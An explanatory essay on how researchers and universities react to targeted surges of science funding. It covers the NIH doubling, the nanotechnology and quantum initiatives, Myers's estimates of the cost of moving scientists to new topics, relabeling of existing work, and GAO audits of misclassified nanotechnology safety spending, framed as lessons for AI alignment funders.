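# How scientific communities respond to surges of targeted research funding, and what this suggests for AI alignment

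## What a surge of targeted research funding is

A targeted funding surge is a large, rapid rise in the money reserved for one scientific field or problem. Governments pay for most surges and foundations for some. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) lists American examples going back to the 1950s: the huge rise in federal research spending provoked by the Soviet satellite Sputnik, then smaller surges for the Apollo moon program, the War on Cancer and nanotechnology.

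A legislature can double a research budget in a few years, but not the number of trained scientists, so the early effects of a surge depend heavily on whether existing researchers and universities change subject, hire, or describe the same project in new words to get the money. Economists and historians have studied these reactions in biomedicine, nanotechnology, computing and other fields. Their findings are useful to funders of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because many of these funders want the field to grow quickly.

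### Speed, size and a named purpose

A targeted surge is an increase in research funding that is fast, large relative to the existing field, and meant for a purpose the funder names in advance. None of these features has an agreed threshold, and the well-known cases show them to varying degrees.

Funding for a field can grow quickly. US federal spending on quantum information science, the use of quantum physics to compute, communicate and measure, more than doubled between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2022. Congress created a national program for the field in 2018. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024), federal agencies spent $456 million on the field in fiscal 2019, $690 million in 2020 and $1.04 billion in 2022.

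By contrast, the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, grew steadily from $30.3 billion in 2015 to $47.7 billion in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). This 57 percent rise came in yearly steps of 3 to 9 percent, and after inflation in research costs it was about 27 percent. A university can probably meet such steady growth with its ordinary hiring.

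A funding surge is large or small only relative to the field that receives it. The BRAIN Initiative, which NIH launched in 2014 to develop tools for studying the brain, had $680 million in 2023, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. That was about 1.4 percent of the NIH budget. The NIH institute for neurological disorders and stroke, only one of several that study the brain, had $2.6 billion of its own the next year. BRAIN was therefore a modest addition to neuroscience as a whole, but presumably an enormous one for the much smaller group of people who build instruments for recording from neurons. Much of the disagreement about how big a surge was comes from defining the field more broadly or more narrowly.

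Part of a measured surge may also be a change in what people count. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal program for research on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometers in size, has never had a central budget. Its total is the sum of what each agency reports as nanotechnology spending. That sum rose from $464 million in 2001 to $1.91 billion in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*, a 2016 primer. NIH's reported spending rose from $215 million in 2007 to $305 million in 2008, about when NIH changed how it sorted projects into categories. The agency cautioned that differences from earlier years need not reflect any change in money received or research done.

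A surge is targeted when the money is reserved for a named purpose. If money is available only for quantum research, a physicist who works on something else must change either the work or its description to get any. A general budget increase doesn't create this pressure. The 2009 economic stimulus law gave NIH more than $10 billion, an increase of a third on its regular budget for that year. This increase was large and fast, but it was not targeted, because the law aimed at economic recovery and scientists did not have to move to a favored field to benefit.

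### Why the NIH doubling is a borderline case

The most studied surge, the doubling of the NIH budget, fits the definition only in part. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress and two presidents raised the budget from $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion, with increases of 14 to 16.5 percent every year. A bipartisan coalition in Congress had wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. Adjusted for consumer prices, the budget grew by 76 percent in those five years, compared with 40 percent in the decade before.

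On speed and size there is no argument. The trouble is the purpose, which was medical research in general. Congress does not usually direct NIH money to particular diseases or projects. It divides the budget among the agency's institutes and centers, whose staff decide how much goes to each program, and a large share of what they fund is work that scientists themselves proposed. A cell biologist in 1999 could benefit from the doubling without changing anything about her research. (A physicist might have seen it as more targeted, since the new money favored biomedicine over physics.)

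The doubling is therefore good evidence about how rapid growth affects hiring and training, and about the damage when growth stops, but weak evidence about whether money can draw scientists to a topic they would not have chosen.

### How the money reaches scientists

Much of the money in a surge is paid as grants. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) defines a grant as an upfront payment for research whose results nobody can fully specify in advance. Unlike a lender, the funder cannot ask for the money back if the project fails. A prize, by contrast, pays only after success, and a research contract specifies what the researcher must deliver.

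With an investigator-initiated grant, the scientist chooses the topic. The standard NIH version is the R01, which funds a scientist's independent laboratory. Officials at the US Public Health Service put this system together by the middle of 1946, when they took over expiring wartime research contracts and turned them into what they called "contract grants." NIH still works largely this way, and its priorities emerge from what scientists propose and what reviewers like. An agency that wants more science of every kind can pay for more of these grants.

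An agency that wants more research on a particular topic often issues a request for applications (RFA), in which it names the topic and sets aside money for it. Scientists design their own projects, but only projects on the topic are eligible. The NIH BRAIN Initiative publishes topical calls and chooses among the applications in two steps. Outside scientists first score each application for scientific and technical merit. The high-scoring applications are then sorted by relevance to the program's priorities, so an excellent score does not guarantee an award.

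A third route is to fund research centers. The funder pays a university or a national laboratory to assemble a group of scientists, or equipment that many groups can share, and commits to several years of support. The quantum program set up two groups of centers, the National Science Foundation's Quantum Leap Challenge Institutes and the Department of Energy's National Quantum Information Science Research Centers. Centers leave behind buildings, instruments and technical staff that still cost money after the award runs out.

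At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a program manager picks a goal and recruits teams to pursue it. The manager is usually a technical specialist appointed for a few years. Teams typically work under contracts with milestones, and the manager can stop funding a team that falls behind. Several other agencies have copied this model, including the energy agency ARPA-E. ARPA-E identified a gap in research on semiconductor materials and created a program called SWITCHES to address it, asking only for applications on power devices that could handle roughly 200 to 2,000 volts.

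Azoulay and Li think this top-down style makes sense when a funder is confident it knows what it wants and can specify it. When a funder wants to back the most promising work but lacks the information to identify it, they favor letting scientists propose projects. They also concede that the long argument between the two camps has not always rested on much evidence. The choice also matters in a surge because a manager with a contract can see fairly quickly whether a team is doing the work it promised, while a grant leaves the scientist room to return to an older interest.

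### Who applies, who judges and who gets paid

In peer review, other experts in the field evaluate a proposal. At NIH the reviewers sit on standing panels called study sections. There were sixteen of these in 1946 and 178 by the time Azoulay and Li wrote. The panels rank the applications, and the agency funds as many of the high-ranking ones as its budget allows. The success rate is the share of applications that win funding. For R01 and equivalent grants in 1998, just before the doubling began, it was 35 percent for scientists who had received NIH funding before and about 21 percent for those who had not.

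The principal investigator, normally a professor, holds the grant and leads the laboratory it pays for. In biomedicine, principal investigators do relatively little of the hands-on work. Much of it is done by graduate students, who are studying for a doctorate, and postdocs, who already have one and work for a few years in someone else's laboratory, hoping to get their own. Postdocs rarely apply for R01s; the typical first-time applicant is a newly hired assistant professor. By 1999 the American life sciences had about three postdocs for every four tenured professors, many more postdocs than could expect to replace those professors.

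New grants let a principal investigator take on students and postdocs almost at once, whereas a university needs much longer to create a permanent professorship. In the first years of a surge, the workforce therefore tends to grow fastest among students and postdocs, who have the least secure jobs and the longest careers ahead of them.

Job security also depends on where a salary comes from. Soft money is salary that depends on winning grants rather than being guaranteed by the employer. A researcher on soft money who loses a grant may lose the job, while a professor on guaranteed pay loses staff and equipment. People on soft money therefore have strong reasons to follow a funder's priorities and to leave when those priorities change.

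Universities also have a financial stake in grants through indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. If a university's rate is 50 percent, a grant with $400,000 of eligible research costs brings the university another $200,000. The founders of the NIH system set the rate at 8 percent, partly so that poorer institutions would not lose money by hosting research. In February 2025 NIH announced a cap of 15 percent, but a federal court blocked it that April, and an appeals court upheld the block in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress then kept a provision in the 2026 budget law that bars the government from changing how NIH sets the rates. A university deciding whether to build laboratories for a newly fashionable field takes expected indirect-cost income into account.

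### The main cases

Most of the evidence on surges comes from six American programs. Some have ended and others are still spending. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) counts nearly $47 billion for nanotechnology since 2001, including the money requested for 2026. Agencies have kept funding research under the quantum program, although the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) noted in June that the program's 2018 law had expired in 2023 and that Congress had not renewed it.

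| Program | Years | Money (not adjusted for inflation unless marked) | Purpose | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion in total | Machine intelligence, with military uses in view | Ended |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion in total, in 1991 dollars | Sequence the human genome | Finished; the NIH genome institute has $663 million for 2026 |
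| NIH doubling | 1998–2003 | From $13.7 billion to $27.2 billion a year | Medical research in general | NIH has $47.5 billion for 2026, worth 10.3% less than its 2003 budget after inflation |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | 2001 to present | From $464 million in 2001 to $1.91 billion in 2010 | Understand and control matter at the nanoscale | Estimated $2.12 billion in 2025; White House request of $1.45 billion for 2026 |
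| BRAIN Initiative | 2014 to present | $680 million in 2023 | Tools for studying the brain | $321 million in 2025; its temporary supplement ran only through fiscal 2026 |
| National Quantum Initiative | 2018 to present | From $456 million in 2019 to $1.04 billion in 2022 | Quantum computing, networking and sensing | About $1.0 billion in 2024; founding law expired in 2023, with no renewal by June 2026 |

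### How scientists and universities can respond

Funders usually hope for redirection, a real change in what scientists study. Relabeling is easier for scientists, who describe work they would have done anyway in the terms of the funded category. Laboratories can also expand, but they face an adjustment cost. This is the expense and disruption of changing the size of a research workforce, and it rises with the speed of the change. Universities can hire faculty and construct buildings, relying on money that may last only a few years.

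Researchers and institutions also compete for the new money, which may spread widely or concentrate where funding was already plentiful. Advocates make promises to win and keep the funding, often using an umbrella term, a broad label such as nanotechnology that groups different lines of research under one promise. When a temporary program ends, the people it supported can face a funding cliff, a sharp fall in money, and they may leave, find other backers or continue the field in another form. Funders can try to make the rise and fall less severe by increasing funding more gradually or by helping laboratories through the decline.

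## How much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied which scientists answer NIH's requests for applications (RFAs) on specific topics instead of relying on the open competition for investigator-initiated grants. He estimated from their choices that NIH had to offer roughly four times as much funding in expectation to get a typical scientist to accept a project modestly farther from their earlier work. A later Swedish study found that scientists who won money in targeted calls moved toward the topic no more than applicants who lost. Targeted calls can still be useful, because a call needs only a few good applicants, and funders can often find them among scientists already working on related topics.

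### Measuring the distance to a topic

An RFA includes a written statement of the research the agency wants. Myers compared that text with the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers, using the method by which the National Library of Medicine finds related articles in PubMed, its database of biomedical literature. The method gives every topic in a document a weight, which is higher if the document mentions the topic often and lower if the topic is common across all documents. To compare two documents, *a* and *b*, it multiplies their weights topic by topic and adds up the results:

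similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ (weight of topic *j* in *a*) × (weight of topic *j* in *b*)

The method gives two papers a high score if they both discuss a rare parasite at length, but adds almost nothing to the score if they both mention cells. Its developers tuned it to agree with people's judgments of which papers are related.

Myers illustrated these scores with a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, asking what the researchers might do next given how far NIH applicants usually stray from their past papers. A monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be a close next project. An average one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also tested in monkeys. A distant one would be a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. Each step in this series is about one standard deviation of similarity. The fourfold figure is the price of the first step, from the dengue vaccine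 to the vaccine against the HIV-like virus, though most outsiders would call both projects the same kind of science.

The measure depends on words, so a scientist who borrows the vocabulary of a funding call can seem to have changed topics without changing the work. This is a bigger problem for estimates of how far applicants moved after the call than for Myers's estimates of who applies, which rely on papers written before the call came out.

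### The decision to apply

Myers paired every scientist in his data with every RFA, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. He then modeled the chance of applying as

Pr(apply) = α + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × expected rivals + controls

The purse is the total money set aside for the call. The controls include the year and the NIH institute, and the model also allows for some scientists being more eager to apply than others.

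The term for rivals matters because a large purse attracts competitors. A scientist may skip a large call because she expects many others to apply, and an analyst who ignores this will underestimate how much money matters to her. Nobody records how many rivals scientists expect, so Myers estimated it. He first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from only the size of the purse and her similarity to the call. He then added up everyone else's predicted chances to get the number of rivals she expected. He had to assume that one scientist's similarity to a call affects other scientists only by making her more likely to compete, though the applicants he talked to gave him no reason to doubt this.

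In one version of the model, a purse one standard deviation larger raised the estimated chance of applying by 2.4 in 10,000 before the correction for rivals and by 4.1 in 10,000 after it. Being one standard deviation closer to the topic raised the chance by 17.5 in 10,000, about four times as much as the corrected effect of money. Both effects are large relative to the average chance of applying, which was only 5.5 in 10,000.

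The effect of similarity is also very uneven. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile were still, in practice, unlikely to apply.

The "elasticity" in the title of Myers's paper combines the two effects. It is the percentage change in similarity that a 1 percent change in expected funding can bring about, with the scientist no more and no less willing to apply than before:

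elasticity = (φ / σ) × (purse / similarity)

In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that 10 percent more money makes up for a project being about 1 percent less similar to the scientist's past work.

Myers also looked for the same cost in the size of awards. Among grants in the same research area and year, he found that first-year awards were about 9 percent larger under RFAs than in the open competition. When he compared awards to the same scientist, the gap was about 22 percent. If scientists could change topics at no cost, they would apply to the better-paying RFAs until this advantage disappeared, so Myers interprets it as compensation for the trouble of moving. But if scientists dislike RFAs for reasons unrelated to how far they have to move, part of the premium compensates for that dislike.

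### One scientist's price in dollars

Suppose a virologist has an even chance of winning an investigator-initiated grant worth $400,000 a year, which is close to the average first-year award in Myers's data, including indirect costs. Her expected funding is $200,000 a year. An RFA would have to raise her expected funding to $800,000 a year to make her equally willing to pursue a project one standard deviation farther away. If her odds in the RFA are also even, the grant must be worth $1.6 million a year, which is $1.2 million more than the grant she would otherwise have sought. If the RFA guaranteed her an award, the grant would only need to be worth $800,000 a year. A funder can therefore attract scientists to a new topic with better odds as well as bigger grants, although better odds require either more awards or fewer competitors.

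Earlier versions of the study gave similar magnitudes. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), also gave a fourfold increase, equivalent to an extra $1 million a year. Myers's 2017 dissertation put a shift of one standard deviation at about $1.6 million in expected grant value.

Even a small move may take a lot of money because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and because a scientist who changes subject gives up part of the advantage of knowing one subject well. Many scientists also like what they already work on. Myers's estimate includes both the expense of moving and the reluctance to move, without separating them.

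The figure may not apply to every topic. NIH staff told Myers that they wrote RFAs largely to fill "portfolio gaps," subjects with no active NIH grants. If scientists had been avoiding those subjects because they were dull or difficult, some of the money was needed to overcome that reluctance, and moving scientists into a fashionable field might take less. Pressure from Congress may have lowered the figure, since lawmakers tend to ask for research on diseases with active lobbies, and those diseases also tend to offer good scientific opportunities. NIH dilutes these requests, however. When Congress asked for research on Zika after the outbreak, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call for countermeasures against a long list of pathogens.

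Scale is a larger problem in applying the number to a surge. Myers warns that his conclusions hold for RFAs as NIH used them in that period, when they were a modest supplement to the open competition. A surge might cost less per scientist, because colleagues, journals and conferences would move too. It might also cost more, once the scientists nearest the topic had already moved. His data don't show which effect is stronger.

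### Whether winning the money changes the research

Funders care about the research people do after a call, and the evidence on this is less settled. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. The foundation gave them the names of the winners and also of the losing applicants, which researchers seldom get. For each call, they also found comparable scientists in the same fields who could have applied but did not. They used topic-detection software to measure how closely each person's publications matched the wording of the call, then compared how much this changed in each group from before the call to after it.

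Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did, but any difference in speed between winners and losers was too small to distinguish from chance. The lack of extra movement among winners was most striking for men and for junior scientists. Differences in how much people published after the call did not explain the result.

Mancuso and Broström expected two effects. The "funding effect" comes from the grant, which gives winners the means and the obligation to do the promised work. The "application effect" comes from preparing the proposal. Applicants read about the topic, think up projects and recruit partners, and those who lose may carry on with a cheaper version or another funder's money. The results fit an application effect and show no sign of a funding effect.

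The same results would appear if writing a proposal had no effect and the applicants, winners and losers alike, would have moved toward the topic anyway. Matching applicants with similar non-applicants corrects only for differences that show up in published papers. A chemist who decided last year to work on batteries has no battery papers yet, so matching could pair her with a colleague who has no such plans, even though she is far more likely to answer a call about batteries. A funder could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing which interested scientists may submit a full proposal.

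Other studies leave the question open. Ayoubi and colleagues, whose results Mancuso and Broström describe, followed 775 applicants to a Swiss program for interdisciplinary work and found that both winners and losers published more than comparable scientists who had not applied. This suggests that applying itself raised their output, though ambitious people may also be more likely to apply. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided this problem by offering a national sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, and longer or larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. But they concluded that a grant's design affects who seeks it more than what recipients do. Their survey covered research strategy rather than topic, but its results favor the view that funders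 mostly select people.

Myers reports in his slides that targeted NIH grants significantly changed the direction of winners' research, which conflicts with the Swedish results. The two countries may really differ. Many European governments give universities block funding, which could let Swedish applicants who lost pursue the idea anyway, while an American laboratory without a grant may have to drop it. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the Swedish comparison understates what the calls achieved, because the calls also prompted some of the losers' move to the topic.

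Accounts also differ somewhat on how long the NIH winners stayed on the new topic. Mancuso and Broström say Myers found that winners at first published work very close to the RFA and that the similarity declined a few years after the award. In his slides, Myers says the redirections do persist. Both can be right if winners drift part of the way back but remain closer to the topic than they would have been without the grant. His analysis follows publications for five years after the funding decision, about the length of a single large grant, so it cannot show what happens a decade after the money ends.

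*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions and publications from European Union and NIH health programs. It found that strategic funding had clearly reshaped the projects but had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers. Part of this gap may be due to scientists relabeling existing work, and part to scientists who meant what they proposed but then found their old line of work easier to finish.

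### Why a call can succeed when few scientists move

Myers's evidence that few scientists will change topic for money does not show that targeted calls fail, because an RFA does not have to move the whole profession. In the sample he used to study productivity, the average targeted competition drew about 25 applications and made about nine awards. American biomedicine is large enough that most topics have a few dozen capable people working close by, and they are the ones who apply, since scientists are much more likely to enter a competition whose topic is similar to their own work. In his dissertation, the earlier version of the study, Myers found about 10 percent more research on the subjects that RFAs targeted.

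NIH also did not get worse science by targeting its funding. Myers compared 4,949 applications to RFAs with 29,488 to the open competition. Applicants in both groups had previously published about 17 papers as first or last author. The RFA applicants were less often new investigators (20 percent versus 26 percent) and more often physicians. After the decision, they published about 10 papers as first or last author, compared with 9 for the others. In the analysis with the most controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals in which scientists published by about 7 percent. Myers concludes in the published paper that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

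That offset depends on which scientists already work on related topics. Mancuso and Broström attribute the additional publications mostly to the kinds of scientists and science that RFAs attracted, rather than to the format of the grant. A funder that picks a topic with few productive scientists in related areas should not expect the same increase. Publication counts also don't measure whether anyone solved the problem the funder cared about.

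French evidence is less favorable. Carayol and Lanoë (2017), as summarized by Mancuso and Broström, studied a project-funding agency that France created in 2005 and that ran both thematic and open calls. Research funded through the open calls was cited more, but scientists funded through the thematic calls widened their circle of co-authors more. New co-authors can help scientists enter a field without retraining from scratch. Work with unfamiliar partners may also take longer to produce results, though the French comparison does not establish that this explains the lower citations.

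RFAs are inefficient mainly because they overpay some scientists. NIH cannot adjust the premium to how far each applicant's current work is from the topic, so a scientist already working on it gets the same premium as one who has to buy new equipment and learn a new literature. A small premium is enough if a funder wants only the scientists closest to the topic. To build a much larger field, it has to offer enough to attract people from more distant topics, and it pays that larger premium to everyone closer as well.

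### The recent fall in targeted calls at NIH

NIH has sharply cut its use of targeted announcements since Myers did his work. The most detailed account is *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* by Elizabeth Ginexi, who managed NIH grant programs for 22 years, left in April 2025 and strongly opposes the changes. She writes that officials told NIH staff that April to halve the number of funding announcements within a year. From May, each institute could submit only five targeted announcements for approval. NIH posted 83 percent fewer announcements in 2025 than in recent years. That count covers all announcements, but the policy is to rely mostly on broad ones that accept any project within an institute's mission, so targeted calls have probably fallen at least as steeply.

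The reduction continued into 2026. NIH now requires institutes to publish a forecast before they develop a new announcement. By early 2026, Ginexi had counted 205 open forecasts that were past their promised publication dates and 28 that NIH had permanently canceled. NIH presents the changes as simplification, while Ginexi (2026) told a House task force in June that they transfer authority from scientists to political appointees.

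NIH has replaced many of its targeted calls with a list of "Highlighted Topics," which have no reserved money or special review panels. It had long issued some announcements without reserved money alongside its RFAs, but Myers left those out of his study. His estimates are therefore little help in predicting how many scientists will move to a topic that NIH encourages without setting money aside.

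## Relabeling existing work to fit a funded category

Since it takes so much money to get a scientist to change topics even slightly, many will find it easier to keep doing the same work and describe it differently. Particle toxicologists, who study what fine dust does to the lungs, described doing this in interviews for *Toxicology as a nanoscience?* (Kurath and Maasen, 2006). Their field had long called its smallest particles "ultrafine." One toxicologist said that when governments began to fund nanotechnology, an application using the word "nano" became much more likely to succeed than one using "ultrafine." Another called the new word a fashion and a "proposal strategy."

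A new label on an old project can have several explanations, and not all of them reflect badly on the scientist, even though these remarks sound like confessions.

### Four explanations for a new label

A scientist has relabeled her work if, without the special money, she would run the same experiments under another title. If she would run different experiments, the money has redirected her. Scientists interviewed for the Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions moved them to COVID, which is a clear case of redirection.

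Relabeling is honest when the existing work really does belong to the new category. A reviewer can test this by removing the fashionable word from the proposal and asking an expert whether the remaining aims and methods meet the funder's definition. Agencies can also misreport work by counting a project under a heading its scientist never claimed. Comparing the proposal with the agency's records will reveal the mismatch.

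Relabeling concerns why the description changed, and recognition concerns whether the new description is true. One project can therefore be both.

Colloids are fine particles suspended in another substance, as in paint or milk. A colloid chemist in 2002 might have studied why silica particles 50 nanometers across clump together in paint. She could then have applied to a nanotechnology program with a project called "Controlled Assembly of Silica Nanoparticles."

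- **Redirection:** Look at what she planned before the program existed. If her notebooks already list these experiments, the money has not redirected her. It has if she now proposes hollow particles that carry drugs, has found a cell biologist to work with, and would drop the idea if the application failed.
- **Relabeling:** Suppose a paint research fund offered her the same sum for the same experiments. If the old title would come back, she changed it for the money.
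- **Recognition:** With "nano" struck out, an expert would still see particles of the right size. But the usual American definition also asks for new properties or functions specific to that scale. If her particles clump for the same reasons as particles ten times larger, a strict expert would turn her down.
- **Misreporting:** Suppose she wrote that her particles could filter arsenic out of drinking water, and the agency listed the grant as research on the dangers of nanoparticles. Her project would be in the wrong category although everything she wrote was true.

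Real cases are harder to sort. One German toxicologist told Kurath and Maasen that "we have always been 'nano'," because the group had worked with nanoscale particles for more than ten years before using the word. The toxicologist also said that European support for ultrafine research had shrunk after "nano" appeared, and that the group had been seeking nanotechnology money ever since. This case involves both recognition and relabeling. We can't tell from the study how common either is, because Kurath and Maasen interviewed fifteen leading scientists, chosen for what they could contribute rather than as a representative sample.

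### How a range of sizes became a funding category

Scientists worked at the nanometer scale long before the word "nanotechnology" attracted funding. Histories of nanotechnology now list the 1986 Nobel Prize for the scanning tunneling microscope, which can image single atoms, among the field's great moments. According to Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, the microscope's inventors placed their work in surface science and did not mention nanotechnology in their acceptance speech. Several European governments had small nanotechnology programs by the mid-1990s, but many researchers saw no need for the word and were content to call their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* imagined machines that build objects atom by atom, made the word famous.

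The National Nanotechnology Initiative grew out of a meeting in 1997. Mihail Roco, the adviser on nanotechnology at the National Science Foundation (NSF), organized it to bring together scattered work at different federal agencies. An interagency group met throughout 1998 and worked out a common vision, and President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000. The NSF had its own reasons to favor a broad program. It has no single mission like spaceflight or defense to justify its budget. In *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Gallo (2009) argues that the NSF has long built political support by funding more kinds of researchers and by joining initiatives with more powerful agencies.

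Most scientific fields form around a kind of object or question, but the initiative's range of 1 to 100 nanometers specifies neither. Proteins, the pigment grains in some sunscreens and the thin films in computer chips all fall within it. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), the physicist Richard Jones, who worked in the area and advised a British funding agency, lists more than a dozen older fields that joined, including precision engineering, surface science, molecular electronics, polymer physics, colloid chemistry and the biophysics of single molecules. All of them were well developed before nanotechnology became a government priority.

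Jones describes nanotechnology as a "socio-political project," imposed on scientists by political and cultural forces more than created by scientists themselves. Once significant money was attached to the word, existing fields had a clear incentive to align themselves with it. But he adds that the relabeling fit a change already under way. Physical scientists were giving less credit for testing theories and more for making devices that worked, and leading journals increasingly ran papers that he sums up as "we made a nanowidget." He suspects this happened because patents were becoming more important to universities.

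Jones cautions that these are personal observations, not a systematic study. If he is right, they complicate the test for redirection, because a chemist who turned from theory to devices in 2003 might have done so without the initiative.

### How the label attracted newcomers and who tried to keep them out

Rip and Voß call nanotechnology an umbrella term and explain how such terms take hold. Scientists want support, and officials want research they can defend as useful to society. A phrase that suits both sides lets them strike a deal without settling exactly what it covers. Colloid science, the imaginary chemist's own discipline, began in much the same way. In the 1910s and 1920s, its promoters used the label to seek support, presenting colloids as a fourth phase of matter and the key to understanding living things.

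Some institutes had added "nanotechnology" to their names before the American funding announcement in 2000, and more did so afterward. Publishers had launched 18 nanoscale journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. At first, scientists could largely pursue their own interests under the new label, but by the late 2000s policymakers expected more in return for the funding. One Dutch consortium had presented its work as basic research with some possible applications, but its successor had to tie much of its research to energy, water, health and food. Scientists who had adopted the label to protect existing work could now face obligations because of it. Relabeling can thus redirect research some years later, which a study of the first round of grants would miss.

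The newcomers were not always welcome. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) follows five communities involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Grodal counts futurists and government officials as the core, and service providers, entrepreneurs and scientists as the periphery. Most of the scientists had another field to belong to, which helps explain why they were on the periphery of this one.

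At first the core groups defined the field broadly, because a bigger field could attract more money and attention. The money then drew in the peripheral groups, some of which stretched the definition further. Eventually this threatened the core groups' identity and access to funds, so they tried to narrow the definition and used it to challenge other people's claims to membership. Peripheral groups that identified only weakly with the field kept pursuing their own interests, whether or not the definition still fitted the people using it.

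A funder that starts with a loose definition and plans to tighten it later should therefore expect a fight, which the field's founders may not win. Drexler's own vision of atom-by-atom manufacturing ended up outside the mainstream and was commonly dismissed as science fiction.

Toxicologists had a smaller version of the same dispute. Some wanted to call any particle under 100 nanometers a nanoparticle, which made decades of research on soot and exhaust eligible for nanotechnology money. Others wanted to reserve the term for particles manufactured on purpose. Both sides had scientific arguments, since manufactured particles have a known composition and combustion particles are usually complex mixtures, but the definition also determined who could apply for the money.

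### What the federal audits found

The best numbers on mislabeled nanotechnology research come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Agencies reported spending $37.7 million in fiscal 2006 on research into the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology, about 3 percent of their $1.3 billion total for the field. *Nanotechnology: Better Guidance Is Needed* (GAO, 2008) examined whether the projects counted in the $37.7 million were actually about these risks.

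GAO examined all 119 projects that five agencies had listed, which covered 96 percent of the reported money. Its auditors independently reviewed each project from documents such as abstracts and grant applications. They discussed doubtful cases with agency officials and changed their verdict if the officials gave good reasons. GAO concluded that 22 projects were not mainly about risk. These accounted for $6.5 million, or about 18 percent of the money, which GAO rounded up to 20 percent in its summary. NSF had funded 20 of the 22, nearly a third of the projects it had listed.

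Many of the misplaced projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Some NSF grants were for better water filters, and a project at the federal institute for workplace safety was developing sensors for toxic gases. Scientists had begun many of these projects under a category for environmental improvement, which the initiative dropped when it adopted a new classification in fiscal 2005. Program managers told GAO that they had then put the projects under safety because no other category fit better.

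The reported total also left out relevant work. It did not include 15 studies of the health risks of nanomaterials that the Food and Drug Administration had paid for from its operating funds, including research on whether skin absorbs the particles in sunscreen. NIH research on drug delivery produced information about toxicity but was classified under other headings because safety was not its main purpose.

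GAO looked again at projects from fiscal 2010, when reported safety spending had risen to about $90 million. *Nanotechnology: Improved Performance Information Needed* (GAO, 2012) reported that 18 percent of the projects reviewed were not clearly directed mainly at risks. This finding is weaker than the earlier one, in which the auditors had concluded that a similar share of projects were not mainly directed at risks, so the similar percentages are not evidence of a constant error rate. Still, the reporting problem had survived. GAO had asked the White House science office in 2008 to give agencies better guidance, but it lists that recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented."

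Figures like these are much better evidence of agencies misreporting than of scientists disguising their work, though people sometimes cite them as proof of the latter. The auditors could tell that a project was about water filters because its documents described water filters. A scientist who had disguised the project as a study of risk would have been more likely to pass the audit.

The audits also covered only the projects that agencies had assigned to safety, which received about 3 percent of nanotechnology money in 2006 and about 5 percent in 2010. GAO checked whether those projects were about safety, but not whether the rest of the money went to real nanotechnology or whether any scientist would have done the same work without the initiative.

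### How laboratories adapt to funders

Evidence about what scientists themselves do comes mostly from asking them. For *The art of getting funded* (2006), Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities. As university budgets shrank, the physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries, and between top scientists and the rest. They affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was, so the physicists were doing more than changing titles. In a companion study, *The 'quality myth'* (2006), Laudel found that adapting had only limited success in winning grants, because money tended to go to researchers who already had plenty of it.

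Laudel's *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023) later sorted such responses into four types: changing the funding environment, finding ways to acquire money, finding ways to use it, and adapting the content of research. Relabeling is a way to acquire money, and redirection is a change of content. The third type is easy to overlook. The colloid chemist could propose drug-carrying particles, do enough of that work to satisfy the funder, and spend the rest of her time on paint. Anyone who studied only her proposal would overestimate how much her research had changed.

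British evidence suggests that funders influence research but that laboratories partly offset that influence. *Science Policy in Action* (Morris, 2000), a case study, found that policies aimed at the content of research affected scientists' behavior more than policies on research management. *Scientists' coping strategies in an evolving research system* (Morris and Rip, 2006) found that life scientists softened the effect of policy through their own strategies and compromises. *Professional Autonomy in English and Dutch universities* (Leisyte) describes similar pressure beyond Britain, from European reforms that increasingly sought to steer research agendas from outside the academic community.

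Interviews about relabeling can mislead because scientists may prefer to say that they outwitted a funder than that they obeyed one, and few can be sure what they would have studied otherwise. Gläser and Laudel's *Governing Science* reviews research on how science policy affects the content of science and concludes that little is known so far.

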